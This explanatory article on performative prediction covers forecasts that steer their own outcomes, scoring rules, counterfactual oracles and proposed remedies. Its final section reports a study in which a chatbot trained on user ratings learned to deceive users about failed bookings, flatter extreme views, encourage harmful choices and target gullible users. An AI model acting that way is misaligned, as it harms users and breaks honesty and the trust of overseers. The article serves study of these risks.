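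Ordinary gradient descent shouldn't produce this. Raising the prediction for B increases the loss in the current round and reduces it in the next, but gradient descent uses each round's loss to adjust only that round's predictions. Every step therefore pulls the prediction for B back towards zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. Several learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Random noise sometimes pushes a learner's prediction for B above 0.5. That learner's loss on A then vanishes, so the outer loop copies the learner.

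The learners passed the test without the outer loop, but large populations often failed when it was added, and failure was more common when it intervened more often. They could fail even when the outer loop judged each learner on a single round. A learner that predicts above 0.5 now probably also did so a round ago, so a low loss on A suggests that the learner steers.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see drift away. Any recommender changes its users here, so some of the change is accidental. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but their users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, those trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it,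 which is evidence that the outer loop selected for changing users.

These learners were tiny, and the tests made steering easy. But a company can create an outer loop without population-based training. The bank in the coin example could try the ordinary, stable and optimal models in three separate regions and keep the one with the lowest loss after deployment. With about 4,000 applicants in each region, the optimal model's advantage over the ordinary one would reach two standard errors. The bank would then tend to keep the model that causes the most defaults among applicants with poor records, although nobody at the bank intended this and no model planned it.

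### What a proper scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest expected score can do no better than report their true belief. One proper rule is the quadratic score, which equals 1 minus twice the squared loss. If the forecast is p and the event's actual chance is q,

Expected score = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

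As with squared loss, the score depends on how certain the outcome is (the first two terms) and on the forecast's error (the last term). If q doesn't depend on p, the forecaster can change only the error, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't influence outcomes, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

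When the forecast does influence the outcome, the certainty terms matter too. For the start-up, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a forecast of 95% scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Both are perfectly accurate, but the one that makes survival nearly certain scores much higher. A self-fulfilling forecast of 5% would also score 0.905, so near-certain failure scores as well as near-certain success. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves more generally that, under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring self-fulfilling forecast of a yes-or-no event is either the highest or the lowest one available.

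The best-scoring forecast may not be accurate at all. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's model forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling. Applying the quadratic score to the example's formula gives:

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected score |
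|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecaster who cares only about the score will announce that a bank run is certain. This slightly overstates the chance of a run, and announcing it makes the bank almost certain to fail.

Under the quadratic score, unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, its error equals its distance from 50% multiplied by the slope of the response, meaning how far the actual chance moves per unit change in the forecast. For the biased coin, the slope is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast of 83.3% is 33.3 points from 50%, so the error is 6.7 points. In the researchers' simulations of forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 random linear responses, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

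A different scoring rule can reduce the error. For yes-or-no events with a known limit on the slope, the paper constructs rules that make the error as small as desired. But these rules penalize mistakes very unevenly. If the slope is at most 0.5 and the error must stay within one percentage point, the penalty for a small mistake near 67% has to be about 4,000 times the penalty for the same mistake near 50%. The paper proves that every rule that works has this kind of defect, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even an accurate forecaster would still prefer some self-fulfilling forecasts to others. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* offers a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation, but its model also includes audits.

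These results concern a forecaster who knows how people respond to forecasts and uses that knowledge to maximize the score. Retraining and ordinary gradient descent treat the outcomes as given. When they converge, they reach a self-fulfilling forecast, but they don't select among such forecasts by score. For example, the start-up model that began at 60% settles at 50% and stays there, although 95% would score much better.

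### Why a predictor might not be passive

In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), the builders of a machine meant to predict everything assume it is harmless because it only minimizes prediction error. Other characters give them reasons to doubt this, including a comparison to prediction markets, where a trader can profit by betting on an event and then making it happen. A large predictor might contain many parts that make competing predictions, with training giving more weight to the parts that predict correctly. Training would then favor a part whose predictions came true because people acted on them, just as the market rewards that trader.

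This argument shows that minimizing error doesn't guarantee that a model will leave outcomes alone, but it doesn't show that training favours steering them. Suppose the start-up model averages two parts, one that always says 50% and one that always says 95%. With equal weights it publishes 72.5%, investors put in their money, and the 95% part gains weight. If the 95% part starts with only 40% of the weight, the model publishes 68%, investors hold back, and the 50% part gains weight. Training rewards whichever part started with enough weight to bring about the future it predicts better. It doesn't compare errors between the two futures, so it has no tendency to lead to the more predictable one.

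Something else has to make that comparison. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could happen even if nobody trains a model on the effects of its predictions:

- The model might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores, either by design or because it learned to.
- Selection other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or competition between companies, might favour models that steer.
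- A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once deployed, where it knows that its predictions have effects.
- Developers might build powerful models by a process other than gradient-based training.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the route through selection on a small scale. The route through generalization is harder to rule out by inspecting the training process, because historical data can't show what a model will do when it first has influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an AI system maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions would have a reason to make the world more predictable. The builders in Demski's story were right about what each training step rewards, but they didn't account for everything else that determines which model gets used.

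### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

One proposed remedy is to score a prediction only when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, an automated process hides the oracle's answer from everyone and scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no score, so it gains nothing by influencing them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of what causes the oracle's reward, in which no path leads from the actual world to the reward.

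The drawback is that the published answers can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 10 therefore earns 13 if the forecast is 10, and only a forecast of 17.5 would have come true. The squared error fell to zero for unread forecasts, but by the experiment's formula it levels off at about 19 for published ones.

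Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads an answer that assumes nobody will read it knows the assumption is false. This objection is strong for election or stock price forecasts but weaker for dropout warnings, since a school may want to know what would happen if it did nothing. But to train the oracle, the school would have to withhold some warnings at random, and students who needed help might not get it.

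The method also needs outcomes that an automatic system can check and enough hidden answers to learn from. People can't simply ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because if the first oracle anticipates this, it will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

### Rewarding only the immediate step

A learner that optimizes only the current round's reward should gain nothing by influencing later rounds. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating always lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that optimizes only its current reward should therefore always defect.

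The standard learner learned to defect, but Q-learning, a common method, failed to do so in three of five runs, even though it gave future rewards no weight and had no outer loop. In those runs the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when the reward was −½. Q-learning therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

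Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner influences its environment, a different learner benefits. This cut the unwanted behaviour to near its normal level in both tests, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work in the news simulation.

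A short horizon also doesn't remove the incentive to influence an outcome when the forecast changes the same outcome used to score it. The start-up forecast has only one step, and 95% still scores better than 50%. To remove that incentive, training has to treat the outcome as fixed when it adjusts the forecast, and nobody may then select among the resulting models by how well their published forecasts score.

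### Competing forecasters

Hudson's remedy is for people who use forecasts to choose between actions. The forecaster predicts what would happen under each action, so the forecast no longer affects the outcome of any given action. But the forecaster can still influence which action people choose.

Suppose a good outcome has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, people choose A and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely claims A has only a 20% chance, people choose B, and its honest forecast for B has an expected score of −0.56. The forecaster scores higher by steering people to the worse action because B's outcome is easier to predict.

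With a second forecaster, each can be rewarded with its own score minus the other's. If both give the same false forecast, both get zero. If one instead gives the true 50% for A, and people act on the more optimistic forecast, they choose A. The honest forecaster then scores −0.69 and the other −0.92, so the honest one's reward is about 0.22. Making the outcome easier to predict no longer helps either forecaster, because it would raise both scores. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium people choose the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest.

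In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models without this competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. With competition, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. However, Hudson built the reward for influence into the training, so the experiment tests competition as a remedy but doesn't show how common the problem is.

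The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The list of actions also has to be detailed. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal may still lead them to order something cheap. For the start-up, the "action" would be the combined response of every investor, which no single person chooses.

### Taking away the choice or the feedback

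Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for them in order to act on them, and tries to remove the forecaster's discretion rather than the influence. The oracle reports a range set by a fixed rule. Suppose a start-up's chance of success is 40% without any forecast, and publishing and repeatedly correcting the forecast would lower it to 10%. Under certain conditions, the rule gives a range from 10% to 40%, even if 90% would also be self-fulfilling. A variant of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but the resulting range in this example, 10% to 90%, would be of little use to investors.

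Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, without ever using its deployed answers to update it or the consequences of deployment to select later versions. They prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are very rare to begin with and that nothing in training pushes towards them.

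Training a model only on data its predictions could not have affected rules out the outer training loops that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to influence their own data, but it would also rule out most of what deployers now do to keep models accurate. A bank that stopped retraining on the borrowers it had scored would need another way to learn how borrowers respond to its scores.

### Language models trained on user feedback

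Researchers can use chatbots to test whether training teaches a model to influence its users when influence raises its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the model talked to users played by other language models, these simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts in 28 scenarios, which fell into four groups.

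In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In the political conversations, users liked the chatbot to agree with them. In the booking conversations, a flight booking failed without the user seeing it, and users gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted the failure. In the advice conversations, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly.

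The model started with safety training but learned harmful behaviour in all four groups within a few cycles. It encouraged the therapy users and agreed with extreme political views. When bookings failed, it claimed they had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. When giving advice, it left out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

The researchers then had only some of the therapy users reward encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training helped little. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped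 more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

In most of these results, training rewards the chatbot for pleasing people. The therapy and political users already wanted what the chatbot learned to give them, and their tastes never changed. Targeting the 2% is alarming, but it means finding people who are already easy to please. The chatbot goes further when it falsely confirms bookings, because it earns a good rating by giving the user a false belief.

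The advice conversations do show selection for influence. The chatbot's replies changed users' behaviour, which changed their later ratings, and training reinforced the replies that had this effect. But Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because harmful choices reliably led to good experiences. The result shows that training can reinforce influence on users' behaviour when that influence leads to high reward in few steps.

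The experiment gives less evidence about whether the models chose replies for their effects. When the researchers gave the trained models a private space to reason in, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often the models justified whatever training had rewarded.

The model was also trained to earn good ratings rather than to predict accurately, so the results apply to predictors only by analogy. A predictor trained on fixed records gets no feedback equivalent to the user's thumbs-up, but a company provides such feedback if it chooses predictors by their accuracy after deployment.

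The best-known case involving real users is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on users' ratings. Its sycophancy is consistent with a reward for pleasing users, but OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to show whether it also made them easier to please. A company could test for that effect by randomly giving users either a model trained on their ratings or an older one for several months, then giving everyone the same third model. If users of the rating-trained model then rated flattering replies higher than the other users did, that model had changed them. To show that training selects for this effect, the company would have to find that the effect grows with further rounds of training on ratings.
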